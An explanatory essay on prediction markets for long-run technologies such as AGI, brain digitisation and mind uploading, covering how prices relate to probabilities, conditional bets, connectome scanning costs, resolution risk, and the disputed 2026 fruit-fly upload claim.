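# Prediction markets on long-run technology milestones, and what conditional bets imply about AI progress

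## How bets on distant technologies work

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Elections and sport account for most of the trade. Since the mid-1990s, a smaller group has also traded contracts on technologies that may be decades away, such as a cure for AIDS, a machine as capable as a person, or a human mind copied into a computer. The appeal is that anyone who thinks a price is wrong can make money by correcting it. But most of these markets are small, many use play money, and very few of the bets on the more distant technologies have come due.

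Some of the technologies sound alike but are different. Brain digitisation means recording a brain's structure as data, without running it. Whole brain emulation means running a model of a particular brain that reproduces its behaviour. Mind uploading means emulating a particular person, with their memory and personality preserved. A laboratory could scan a brain without having a program that can run the scan, so a bet on digitisation might pay decades before a bet on uploading, or pay even if uploading never happens.

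Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and each market has its own test for it. *AGI When?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, uses a demanding Turing test, in which judges question a machine and try to show that it isn't human. In a March 2026 copy, which had about 1,100 traders, the expected year for AGI was 2038. Traders do not expect AGI and mind uploading to arrive together. In a July 2025 copy of another play-money market, *Which engineering breakthroughs will happen before 2050?*, which apparently had 76 traders, human-level AGI stood at 94% and human mind uploading at 5%.

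### A contract at 0.34

A contract that pays $1 if somebody uploads a human mind by 2100 might trade at $0.34. A buyer at that price gains 66 cents if the upload happens and loses her 34 cents if it doesn't. Somebody else has to take the other side by buying the matching "no" contract for 66 cents. That buyer gains 34 cents if there is no upload by 2100. The two stakes add up to the $1 that the winner collects.

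The operator of a prediction market does not need to gamble. Robin Hanson's 1992 magazine article *Idea Futures* describes a bank that sells a "yes" bet and a "no" bet on the same question together for $1, and buys such pairs back for $1. One of the two bets will eventually be worth $1, so the bank takes no risk and earns its money from fees.

The step from price to probability goes like this. A trader who gives the event a probability *q* expects to make *q* × 0.66 − (1 − *q*) × 0.34 on each "yes" contract, which simplifies to *q* − 0.34. She gains on average by buying if she thinks the chance is above 34%, and by taking the other side if she thinks it is below. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the two pressures balance, and by convention people read the resting point as "the market gives it 34%". (The sum ignores how long the dollar takes to arrive, which for a contract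 running to 2100 is no small omission.)

### Does 0.34 mean 34%?

The economist Charles Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that nobody had properly justified the convention of reading a market's price as a probability. He worked out what the price would be if traders disagreed, had fixed budgets, cared only about expected winnings and could not individually move the price. Such traders bet their whole budget whenever they expect to gain, so if a "yes" contract that pays $1 costs less than 35 cents, someone who puts the chance at 35% spends as much of her budget on it as someone who is certain.

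At a price of 0.34, a dollar buys about 2.94 "yes" contracts or 1.52 "no" contracts. Every "yes" contract is paired with a "no" contract, so the two totals must match, which happens only when 34% of the money is on "yes". On Manski's assumptions, the price therefore means that 34% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 34%, but it can't be used to work out how far above.

A price of 34% is therefore consistent with a wide range of average beliefs. If 66% of traders think uploading is impossible and the other 34% put its probability just above 34%, the mean belief is about 12%. If 66% put it just below 34% and the rest are certain it will happen, the price is the same but the mean is about 56%. In general, a price *p* implies only that the mean belief lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², a range that is widest for prices near one half.

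Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that hardly anyone bets like this. Their main model gives traders logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of a trader's wealth is worth the same to her. At price *p*, a trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q* buys *y*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] contracts. With $100 and a belief of 42%, she spends about $12 on "yes" at a price of 0.34; with a belief of 50%, twice as far from the price, she spends about $24. Because demand grows in proportion to the disagreement, buying and selling balance when the price equals the mean belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price becomes a wealth-weighted mean. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also simulated other attitudes to risk, and with moderately spread beliefs the price usually fell within a percentage point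 of the mean.

They also used data from an online contest that asked players for their probability that each team would win in four seasons of American football. About 1,320 players answered for a typical game. Real-money prices on the same games were close to the mean or median answer. Where they differed, the prices were further from 50%, the opposite of what the traders Manski assumed would produce.

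Another response, Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), dismissed the objection, asking who had ever claimed that the price was the average belief. The blog post, which discussed an earlier draft of Manski's paper, defended the price because it predicts well, perhaps better than anything else, and said Manski had offered no method that predicts better.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem to have the stronger argument for football and elections, but distant technologies are a harder case. They acknowledge that prices are less trustworthy near 0 or 1, when beliefs are unusually scattered, or when something limits trading, and a small market on mind uploading may well have all three problems. The 2050 list that had uploading at 5% also had commercial cold fusion at 6% and time travel to the past at 1.7%, so it is hard to treat the 5% as anyone's considered estimate. Appealing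 to track record doesn't help either, because a record requires settled bets and a contract on 2100 won't be settled for a long time.

### Hanson's proposal and the Foresight Exchange

Hanson had the idea in 1988, while working in artificial intelligence. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, written for a conference on gambling, Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward researchers more for telling a good story than for being right. With bets, people would lose money for being wrong. One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift geologists dismissed as impossible for decades. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a token stake at 1-to-4 odds, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. To lower that figure, his opponents would have had to bet money against him rather than just ridicule him. Hanson's 1992 article for the transhumanist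 journal *Extropy* applied the scheme to future technology, with questions such as whether and when uploading would be possible.

Gambling law ruled out real money. According to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, a discussion group at the University of Calgary took up the article in 1994, and two of its members had a play-money version on the web within two months of starting work. By July 1995 it had about 1,200 players and 150 claims, on subjects from a cure for AIDS to time travel, according to Arar (1995), in *On-line users bullish about futures market of punditry*. Players received $50 of pretend money a week. One claim, that a real-money version would be created, was on offer at 81 cents. The game was later renamed Foresight Exchange. It had over 1,500 players in June 1996, according to Hanson's web page, *Idea Futures*. Hanson thought its odds were often too optimistic, though Pennock,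 Lawrence and colleagues (2001) found that past prices had matched the frequency of outcomes well.

Kittlitz (1999), the exchange's administrator, mentions in *Status of Idea Futures Project* that the same software ran a separate market for members of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with preparing for future technologies. That market did use real money, but only a little: members added $1,300 at their gathering in 2000. *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (Foresight Institute, 2000) records two claims from that weekend that are early examples of the bets discussed here. The first was that an upload would happen before 2030. The highest bid was 20 and the lowest offer was 60, so the members agreed on very little. The second was that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload, read directly from a particular brain. Its highest bid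 was 52 and its lowest offer was 55. A quarter of a century later, no leading AI system comes from a scanned brain, so the second price looks too high, whatever test a judge might apply for "intelligence".

### What the different platforms reward

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) names Kalshi and Polymarket as the two largest prediction markets. Both use real money and now pay interest on open positions to make long waits more bearable. Traders can profit without correctly predicting the event. For example, someone who buys the uploading contract at 0.34 and sells it at 0.50 after an exciting result in mice makes money even if nobody ever uploads a person. On a very long contract, nearly all the profit a trader can make comes from selling before the contract resolves.

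Manifold's traders cannot cash out its currency, mana, so they play for a larger balance and a reputation. They therefore have little to lose from mistaken or joking bets. Play-money prices can still be accurate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention two mock entrants in a 2003 football contest, one copying its probabilities from a real-money exchange and the other from a play-money one; they came seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. Hypermind (2026) describes a hybrid in which traders use play money and the best of them share cash prizes in proportion to their profits. It had paid out €72,000 across 1,141 markets in twelve years, or about €63 a market.

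Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people state a probability or a date and are scored without any trading. Scoring can reward honesty if the formula is right. In the football contest, players earned 100 − 400(*w* − *q*)² points, where *q* was the stated probability and *w* was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Someone who believes the chance is 34% and says so expects about 10 points. If she says 50% instead, she gets 0, and if she says 0%, she expects to lose 36. The Brier score is the average of the same squared gap over many forecasts. Since no one has to find a counterparty or lock up money, unusual long-run questions are easy to post, but they may attract almost no forecasters. In a copy that seems to date from before March 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first private citizen to live permanently off Earth was 2054, based on three forecasters.

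Prediction polls can be more accurate than prediction markets. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* describes a forecasting tournament in which team polls gave the most accurate predictions once researchers had combined the answers with statistical algorithms. The algorithms gave skilled forecasters more weight directly, whereas a market does so by making them richer.

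The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of chosen specialists and people with strong forecasting records for their probabilities. Panellists don't stake their own money, and few could expect to live to collect a reward for accuracy on a question about 2100.

Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation launched in 2002, is a register of public wagers. The essay *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* gives the rules as of 2017: a $50 fee to post a prediction, at least $200 from each side, even odds only, and all winnings to the winner's chosen charity. The winner's own reward is public credit for being right. The register is a poor source of probabilities because every bet is at even odds. Someone who thinks an event 60% likely and someone who thinks it 95% likely would both bet on it happening, so they can't bet against each other. By February 2017, the site had registered only 29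 bets in fifteen years. One of them, for $20,000, is on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and Manifold's AGI market refers traders to its terms.

### Conditional probability

Many of the more interesting bets involve two events, as in a bet on how likely uploading is if AGI comes first. The conditional probability of B given A is the share of cases with A in which B also happens. Suppose someone sorts 100 equally likely futures as follows (the numbers are made up).

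| | Upload by 2100 | No upload by 2100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| No AGI by 2050 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The overall probability of an upload by 2100 is 34%, the price in the earlier example. If AGI arrives by 2050, the probability is 30 out of 60, or 50%. If it doesn't, the probability is 4 out of 40, or 10%. It is easy to confuse the 50% with the probability of AGI by 2050 given an upload by 2100, which is 30 out of 34, or about 88%. The probability that both happen is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

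Hanson's 1992 article describes a way to trade on such numbers. The bank splits the contract "$1 if AGI" into two, "$1 if AGI and upload" and "$1 if AGI and no upload". With the counts above, the first should trade at $0.30 and the unsplit AGI contract at $0.60. A trader can then buy one "AGI and upload" contract and pay for it by selling half an AGI contract. If AGI does not arrive by 2050, both contracts are worthless and she breaks even. If it does arrive, she owes 50 cents on the half contract she sold. She collects $1 if there is also an upload, for a net gain of 50 cents, and otherwise loses the 50 cents. She has therefore made an even bet on uploading that counts only if AGI comes first. A simpler design gets the same effect by voiding the bet and returning everyone's stakes when the condition fails.

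## What a market on digitising a human brain prices

Nathan Helm-Burger runs a play-money market on Manifold, *Full digitization (not necessarily emulation) of a human brain by 2035*, on whether anyone will have recorded a whole human brain as data by that year. In a copy of the page from 10 July 2025, the price was 34%, with 81 traders and about 11,000 mana of trading. That price is high, given that nobody has yet recorded a whole mouse brain this way.

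The contract pays out only if someone scans a preserved brain finely enough to show its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and gets an estimated 90% or more of them right. The data must include the whole connectome (the map of which neurons connect to which), the approximate strength of the synapses and the type of each cell, such as whether it releases glutamate, GABA or dopamine. They must also include how much myelin, a fatty insulation, surrounds each axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output. Helm-Burger added part of this wording later as a clarification, after a trader who had bet 10 mana on "no" asked whether the data had to cover synapse strength.

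The market doesn't require anyone to run the brain after it is digitised. Helm-Burger believes that this much data would be enough for an accurate emulation, but a trader doesn't have to agree with him to collect a payout.

### What the traders say about AI

Helm-Burger comments that without AI there would be no hope of digitising a human brain in 100 years, let alone 11. He finds it hard to imagine digitisation not happening if AI takes off, but thinks it "still pretty likely" in an "AI-fizzle world". These remarks would be consistent if the AI he considers indispensable is the existing software that traces neurons through images, rather than AGI.

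His optimism depends mostly on microscopes. He asks readers to imagine a light microscope that could scan slices a centimetre thick, and tissue tough enough for technicians to stain, wash and restain for one protein after another. He estimates that such a project would cost less than $100 million. He also hints that he knows of technology that isn't public yet, and points out that Manifold allows insider trading.

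Gerald Monroe, who argues with him, puts the chance under 5%. He expects the work to need a custom facility like a chip factory, costing perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion, and several years of scanning per brain, with nothing to sell at the end. He doesn't think AGI would speed this up enough. Even if prototypes arrived in 2026 and robots began building robots around 2030, he thinks the robot population would have time to double only about twice, and the robots would have easier work to do. He adds that an AI takeoff could draw research money away from brain scanning, though neither man mentions catastrophe.

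### From a preserved brain to a finished scan

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories preserve a brain by pumping fixing chemicals through it as the animal dies, then cut it into slices. For a whole human brain, that presumably requires someone who has agreed in advance and dies where a team can start work at once. The largest piece of human brain imaged at this resolution came from epilepsy surgery and measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain.

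*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons in roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, some 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of them, working at the upper rate, would take about four years to scan a mouse brain with voxels 10 nanometres across. That is 80 machine-years, so a human brain, at 2,400 times the volume, would take about 192,000 machine-years. Finishing in five years would require some 38,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost between $19 billion and $380 billion, and roughly as much again to maintain.

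Light microscopes might be cheaper, as Helm-Burger hopes. They can't normally resolve synapses, but in expansion microscopy researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, making the synapses large enough to see. Using a microscope called ExA-SPIM, one team scanned whole mouse brains, swollen to three times their normal width, in 24 hours for each colour of dye. The microscope recorded 946 million voxels a second. Resolving synapses requires voxels of about 10 to 20 nanometres, and at 20 nanometres a human brain contains 1.5 × 10²⁰ of them. At ExA-SPIM's rate, scanning them all would take about 5,000 machine-years, or five years with 1,000 microscopes.

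This is far better than 38,000, though a factor of eight comes from using coarser voxels. It also assumes a resolution that ExA-SPIM hasn't reached, since the smallest block of tissue that microscope could distinguish was nearly 6,000 times the volume of a 20-nanometre voxel. Expansion microscopists usually work with sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick, well over a hundred times thinner than Helm-Burger's slices. If the job took 1,000 microscopes, his $100 million would leave $100,000 for each one and nothing for anything else. Monroe's guess that a cubic centimetre of brain holds about 66 million synapses makes the task look too easy, because software found about 150 million in the single cubic millimetre from the epilepsy patient.

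The contract also requires cell types to be labelled, which is difficult with electron microscopes because they show a cell's shape well but give little information about its chemistry. Expansion microscopy preserves proteins that dyes can mark, but each extra round of dyeing requires another round of scanning.

E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, also uses proteins to help with tracing. It gives neurons different combinations of 18 marker proteins, which work like barcodes, so that software can recognise the same neuron on either side of a gap. In mouse tissue this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But neurons have to make the proteins themselves, using genes delivered by viruses, and dead neurons can't do that. The method may therefore be useless for a human brain that has already been preserved, unless the person was given the viruses while alive.

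### What tracing costs

After imaging, software traces each neuron from picture to picture. It sometimes cuts one neuron in two or joins two together, and people then have to find and correct the mistakes, which is called proofreading. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome estimated that, for a mouse connectome, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026). Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), adapting Wellcome's figures, also includes $400 million a year for two years to align the images and do the first automatic tracing.

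Even rare errors matter because axons are long. An axon one millimetre long passes through about 50,000 images at 20-nanometre spacing. If software loses track of the axon once in 50,000 images on average, and its errors are independent, the chance of following it all the way is (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 37%. To follow nine in ten such axons all the way, the software can make only one error in about 475,000 images. Many axons are much longer than a millimetre, and a single break can disconnect every synapse beyond it. The 90% in Helm-Burger's contract is therefore harder to reach than it sounds, at least if a synapse counts only when the data assign it to the right neuron.

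Tracing has improved a great deal since Wellcome's estimate. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognise what a real neuron looks like and reject implausible joins. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That reduction would lower Wellcome's estimate for proofreading a mouse brain to between $88 million and $263 million, about the same as the cost of imaging it.

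But nobody has yet proofread a whole mouse brain at that price. Schons estimates that proofreading in rodents costs about $1,000 per neuron in 2026, or $70 billion for a mouse's 70 million neurons. He nevertheless expects the first mouse connectome to cost between $100 million and the low hundreds of millions, because he assumes proofreading will soon be almost entirely automatic. The two estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, and anyone buying "yes" on a human brain is relying heavily on the lower estimate.

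Even PATHFINDER's saving would be far too small for a human brain, which can be digitised only if proofreading takes almost no human time. In the cubic millimetre from the epilepsy patient, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the original release contained only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At 3.5 hours each, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. An 80-fold saving would still leave nearly 4 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 1.9 million people.

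Cost per neuron is a common way to measure progress. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the whole process cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of their findings, projects that the cost will fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $86 billion.

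There are two reasons to be careful with the $1 figure. First, the cost halved about every five years between 1986 and 2024, but it would have to halve more than once a year to fall from $100 to $1 by 2030. Second, the trend compares different animals, and a human brain has about 17 times as much tissue to image per neuron as a zebrafish larva's. Schons reaches a similar total by multiplying his mouse estimate by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome. Since he already assumes that proofreading is almost automatic, the $100 billion is largely the cost that remains after automation by AI.

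### Money and the deadline

It isn't clear who would spend $100 billion on a first human connectome by 2035. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, so the connectome would cost as much as about 200 years of funding at that rate. It also suggests that a coalition of governments, charities and companies might fund human brain emulation "in about a decade or more", at a cost of at least $10 billion.

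The strongest evidence that 34% is too high seems to be the schedule for mapping a mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Wellcome proposed a complete mouse connectome as a goal for 10 to 15 years, or 2033 to 2038 if counted from 2023. The institutions most involved therefore hope to finish a mouse brain at about the time when Helm-Burger's market requires a human brain, which is 2,400 times larger. However, plans that predate PATHFINDER may be too cautious.

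### Multiplying the steps

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trader gives a 0.4 chance that someone funds the project, 0.3 that the imaging finishes in time, 0.5 that software becomes good enough at tracing, and 0.9 that a suitable brain is available with the right labels. If the four are independent, meaning success in one doesn't change the chance of success in the others, the chance of all four is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.054, or about 5%. To reach 34% with four independent, equally likely steps, each would need a chance of about 0.76.

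Calculations like this can make almost any project look hopeless, since anyone can divide a task into more steps and forget to raise the probability of each. If six steps are equally likely to succeed, each needs a probability of about 84% for the total to be 34%. Multiplying the probabilities is also wrong if the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and fast AI progress might help with several at once. It would improve the tracing software, and it might also speed up microscope design and make someone rich enough to fund the project. In the table below, the trader gives fast AI progress a 30% chance and keeps the same overall probability for each step as before.

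| Step | If AI progress is fast (30%) | If it is slow (70%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Imaging | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Tracing | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Brain and labels | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The total has risen from 5% to 12%, even though no single step has become more likely overall. Nearly all of the 12% comes from the fast-AI column, so on these numbers someone betting on digitisation is mostly betting on fast AI progress.

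Even if the steps depend on each other, the chance that all four succeed can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which here is imaging at 30%. Anyone who thinks 34% is right has to believe that every step, including funding, has at least a 34% chance.

Monroe's point about funding matters a lot. Suppose an AI boom draws money away, so the chance of funding is 0.25 if AI progress is fast and about 0.46 if it is slow. The overall chance of funding is still 0.4, but the total drops back to about 5%, and the whole gain from fast AI disappears.

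Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the imaging greatly, but doubts that these gains will multiply through a process with dozens of dependent steps, many of which are limited by the speed of the chemistry. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain would take months even after AGI. That work could be finished before 2035 if AGI comes early enough to leave time for building the microscopes as well.

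Helm-Burger would presumably reject the slow-AI column, where the chance of success is about 1%, since he thinks digitisation likely even if AI fizzles. His position makes sense if a cheap light microscope of the kind he describes is on its way, because money and imaging would then be likely at any speed of AI progress. His disagreement with Monroe is therefore more about microscopes than about AI. Without public evidence for that microscope, 34% is hard to defend, and something nearer 10% seems more reasonable. (The price is also not quite a probability, because traders have to wait ten years for their mana.)

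### Bets that require more than a scan

Other markets pay out only if the digitised brain runs, or only if it reproduces a particular person. Matthew Barnett's market on Manifold, *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed*, has a deadline of 2040. It requires a scan of at least 90% of the synapses, neurons and glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell), and the relevant molecular details. The upload must recall at least ten memories that people who knew the original can confirm, convince a panel of three or more experts that its personality is the same, and score within 5% of the original on cognitive and behavioural tests. Two outside organisations must validate the result.

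A separate group of markets pays out on a formal announcement. Manifold's *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer* has versions for uploads before 2030, 2045 and 2075. Each requires at least ten researchers with doctorates or the equivalent to sign a statement that a person's memories, personality, consciousness and sense of self now operate in a computer. Manifold's *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded* lets traders bet on which of several periods the same event will fall in. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is November 2073.

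| Question | Event | Deadline | Probability | Traders or forecasters | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm-Burger, Manifold | Digitisation | 2035 | 34% | 81 | July 2025 |
| Barnett, Manifold | Tested upload | 2040 | 10% | 10 | December 2025 |
| Several periods, Manifold | Announced upload | 2040 | 34% | 6 | February 2026 |
| Single deadline, Manifold | Announced upload | 2045 | 42% | 6 | May 2025 |
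| Single deadline, Manifold | Announced upload | 2075 | 74% | 15 | February 2026 |
| Metaculus | Full emulation | November 2073 | 50% (median) | 173 | October 2025 |

Definitions can explain the gap between Helm-Burger's 34% and Barnett's 10%. Barnett's conditions include a scan at least as complete as Helm-Burger's, so a tested upload can't be more likely than a digitisation by any given date. If digitisation has a 34% chance by 2035, it has at least that chance by 2040. A 10% chance of uploading by 2040 then implies that, if a brain has been digitised by that date, the chance of a working upload is less than a third. The two probabilities are consistent, but 10% is still generous. Schons tentatively puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, on optimistic assumptions, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from the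 data of many individuals, and a generic brain would fail all of Barnett's tests of memory and personality.

The gap between Barnett's 10% and the 34% for an announced upload by the same year is harder to explain by a difference in definition. The announcement markets don't mention scanning, so in principle an upload could be made without it. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a language model trained on someone's diary, which might copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly. They class it as a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out. Ten researchers might conceivably endorse such a model as an upload, but they would also have to vouch for its consciousness, which Barnett's market doesn't require. Neither market's definition is clearly easier to meet.

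Thin trading is the likelier explanation. In January 2025 the market with several periods had one trader and 15 mana of trading, and its price for an upload by 2040 was 32%. A year later it had six traders and the price was 34%. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, more than the total traded on that question (305 mana), on Barnett's (561) or on the 2045 version (89). In the market with several periods, the first two add up to 52% for an upload before 2050. The larger Manifold market on engineering breakthroughs had uploading by the same deadline at 5%, and no reading of the rules makes a tenfold difference plausible.

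The announcement markets roughly agree with one another. The periods imply 34% for 2040 and 52% for 2050, and the 42% for 2045 lies between them. The periods up to 2070 add up to 76%, slightly more than the 74% for 2075, although the later deadline should have the higher figure. With so few traders, agreement to within a couple of points may only mean that the same people set the prices, not that the prices are sound.

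On Manifold, 15 traders put the chance of uploading before 2075 at 74%, while 173 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of emulation by late 2073 at 50%. Every upload is also an emulation, so uploading is the stricter condition and should be less likely, and the extra year or so can't account for the gap. Metaculus is probably the better guide because more people contributed, though its forecasters have no more settled cases to learn from than the traders do. Metaculus forecasters also give only a 1% chance that emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence, far below the bids of 52 that members of the Foresight Institute made on a similar claim in 2000.

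One commenter on the 2075 market gives a long list of obstacles, from the complexity of synapses to the question of who would volunteer to have their brain destroyed, and calls digitising a brain almost impossible. Another trader has a standing order to put 250 mana on "no" if the price reaches 80%. With the market at 74%, anyone who agrees with the commenter can buy "no" for 0.26 and nearly quadruple their stake if the market resolves "no", but they may have to wait until 2075 to collect.

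## Who decides that a milestone has been reached

Traders in a prediction market are betting on a ruling. If a laboratory uploads a human mind and the judge doesn't believe it, everyone who bought "yes" loses. If the judge falls for a false claim, they win. Let *p* be the chance of the event, *s* the chance that the judge says yes if it happens, and *f* the chance that the judge mistakenly says yes if it doesn't. Ignoring the wait, a contract that pays $1 is then worth

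*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose all the traders agree that an upload by a certain date has a 2% chance, that the judge would accept a real one 95% of the time, and that the chance of a mistaken yes is 4.2% if there is no upload. The contract is worth 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.042, or about 6 cents. Its price is three times the probability of an upload even though no trader is wrong, and roughly two-thirds of that price comes from the chance of a mistaken ruling.

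To get from the price back to the probability of the event, a reader has to calculate (price − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). For long shots the answer depends heavily on *f*. With *s* still at 95%, a price of 6% implies a 3.3% chance of the event if *f* is 3%, a 1.1% chance if *f* is 5%, and no chance at all if *f* is 6%. Higher prices are much less sensitive. With the error rates in the example, the 34% on Helm-Burger's digitisation market would imply a probability of about 33%. But in an April 2025 copy, Manifold had a human upload before 2030 at 9%, and that price could consist almost entirely of *f*. (It could also be noise, since only five people had traded.)

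### Staff, coin holders and market creators

On Kalshi, a staff member decides the outcome of each market, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA decide by staking coins on their votes. Voters on the losing side forfeit their coins to the winners, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote. The hope is that they will expect each other to vote for the truth, and they usually do. But when traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, the voters changed sides several times before settling on "no".

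A vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States went worse. Holders of "yes" contracts pressed for a ruling while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, too late to change the outcome. Polymarket then switched its recommendation to "yes", and "yes" won with 99% of the vote.

Astral Codex Ten treats this as the only outright breakdown among the disputes it describes. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so *f* is probably far below 4% for ordinary questions. But deciding whether a computer contains somebody's mind is much harder than deciding whether a jacket is a suit.

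On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually decides how it resolves, and may not have thought through the wording. In the comments on Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a trader asked what would happen if an upload came first and AGI followed before the deadline. The creator decided that this would count as a yes, and offered to refund the trader's losses if knowing this would have changed their original bet.

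### The fruit fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal". His co-founder had already posted a video in which a virtual fly walks across sand, stops to clean itself and eats some banana, while dots flicker in a picture of its brain. The advisers Andregg thanked included Robin Hanson, who in a 1992 article had suggested betting on when uploading would be possible.

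Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method. The team had combined parts that other researchers had already published. The brain came from a connectome of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, lets the total leak away over time, and fires if the total passes a threshold. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues had published this brain model in 2024. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly with 87 joints.

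The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust or sugar activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model then calculates which other neurons fire. Software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Existing controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next exchange.

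Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons should affect the body. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. It also has about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn their commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of these nerve cord neurons. A separate model of the fly's visual system fed activity into the brain, but Eon concedes this was "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour. The simulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

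Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining what he had measured. The technical post contains no accuracy figure. Futurism, a technology news site, gave the figure as 95% and attributed it to the earlier research on the brain model. Accurately predicting which neurons respond to sugar, for example, is different from accurately reproducing what a fly does all day.

### Why neuroscientists objected

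Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay by neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, points out that three rules could replace the whole connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, because the body model can already do all three. The brain model may well be doing something realistic, but nobody could tell from the video.

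The Carboncopies Foundation, a group that works on brain emulation, made a similar complaint about a "puppet effect". The foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even random signals into something that resembles walking. The foundation wants to compare what happens inside the simulation with what happens inside a living fly. For instance, a fly's brain contains a kind of compass that tracks which way the animal is facing, and an upload should have one that works the same way. The upload should also carry the memories of an individual fly. But the foundation acknowledges that researchers haven't yet agreed on a full list of criteria, which would leave a judge with no accepted standard to apply.

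Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington replied with an experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulation of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a fly's body through an artificial network, which they trained by trial and error using reinforcement learning. The fly walked, even though the neurons supposedly controlling it were modeled on an animal with no legs. Plausible walking is therefore very weak evidence that a simulation contains a fly's brain, or that its wiring matters.

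The scientists who reviewed the preprint for the journal eLife agreed with its view of Eon's claim but thought the experiment needed controls. One suggested shuffling the worm's connections, or replacing them with random ones, to see whether the fly could still walk. Another noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. A third wondered how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if they hadn't set out to build one, which is roughly the problem facing a judge who has to rule on a company's demonstration.

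Eon had released no paper or code, so its method was difficult to copy, and the sphinx doesn't match it exactly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's own post describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. On either account, the ability to walk came from outside the connectome.

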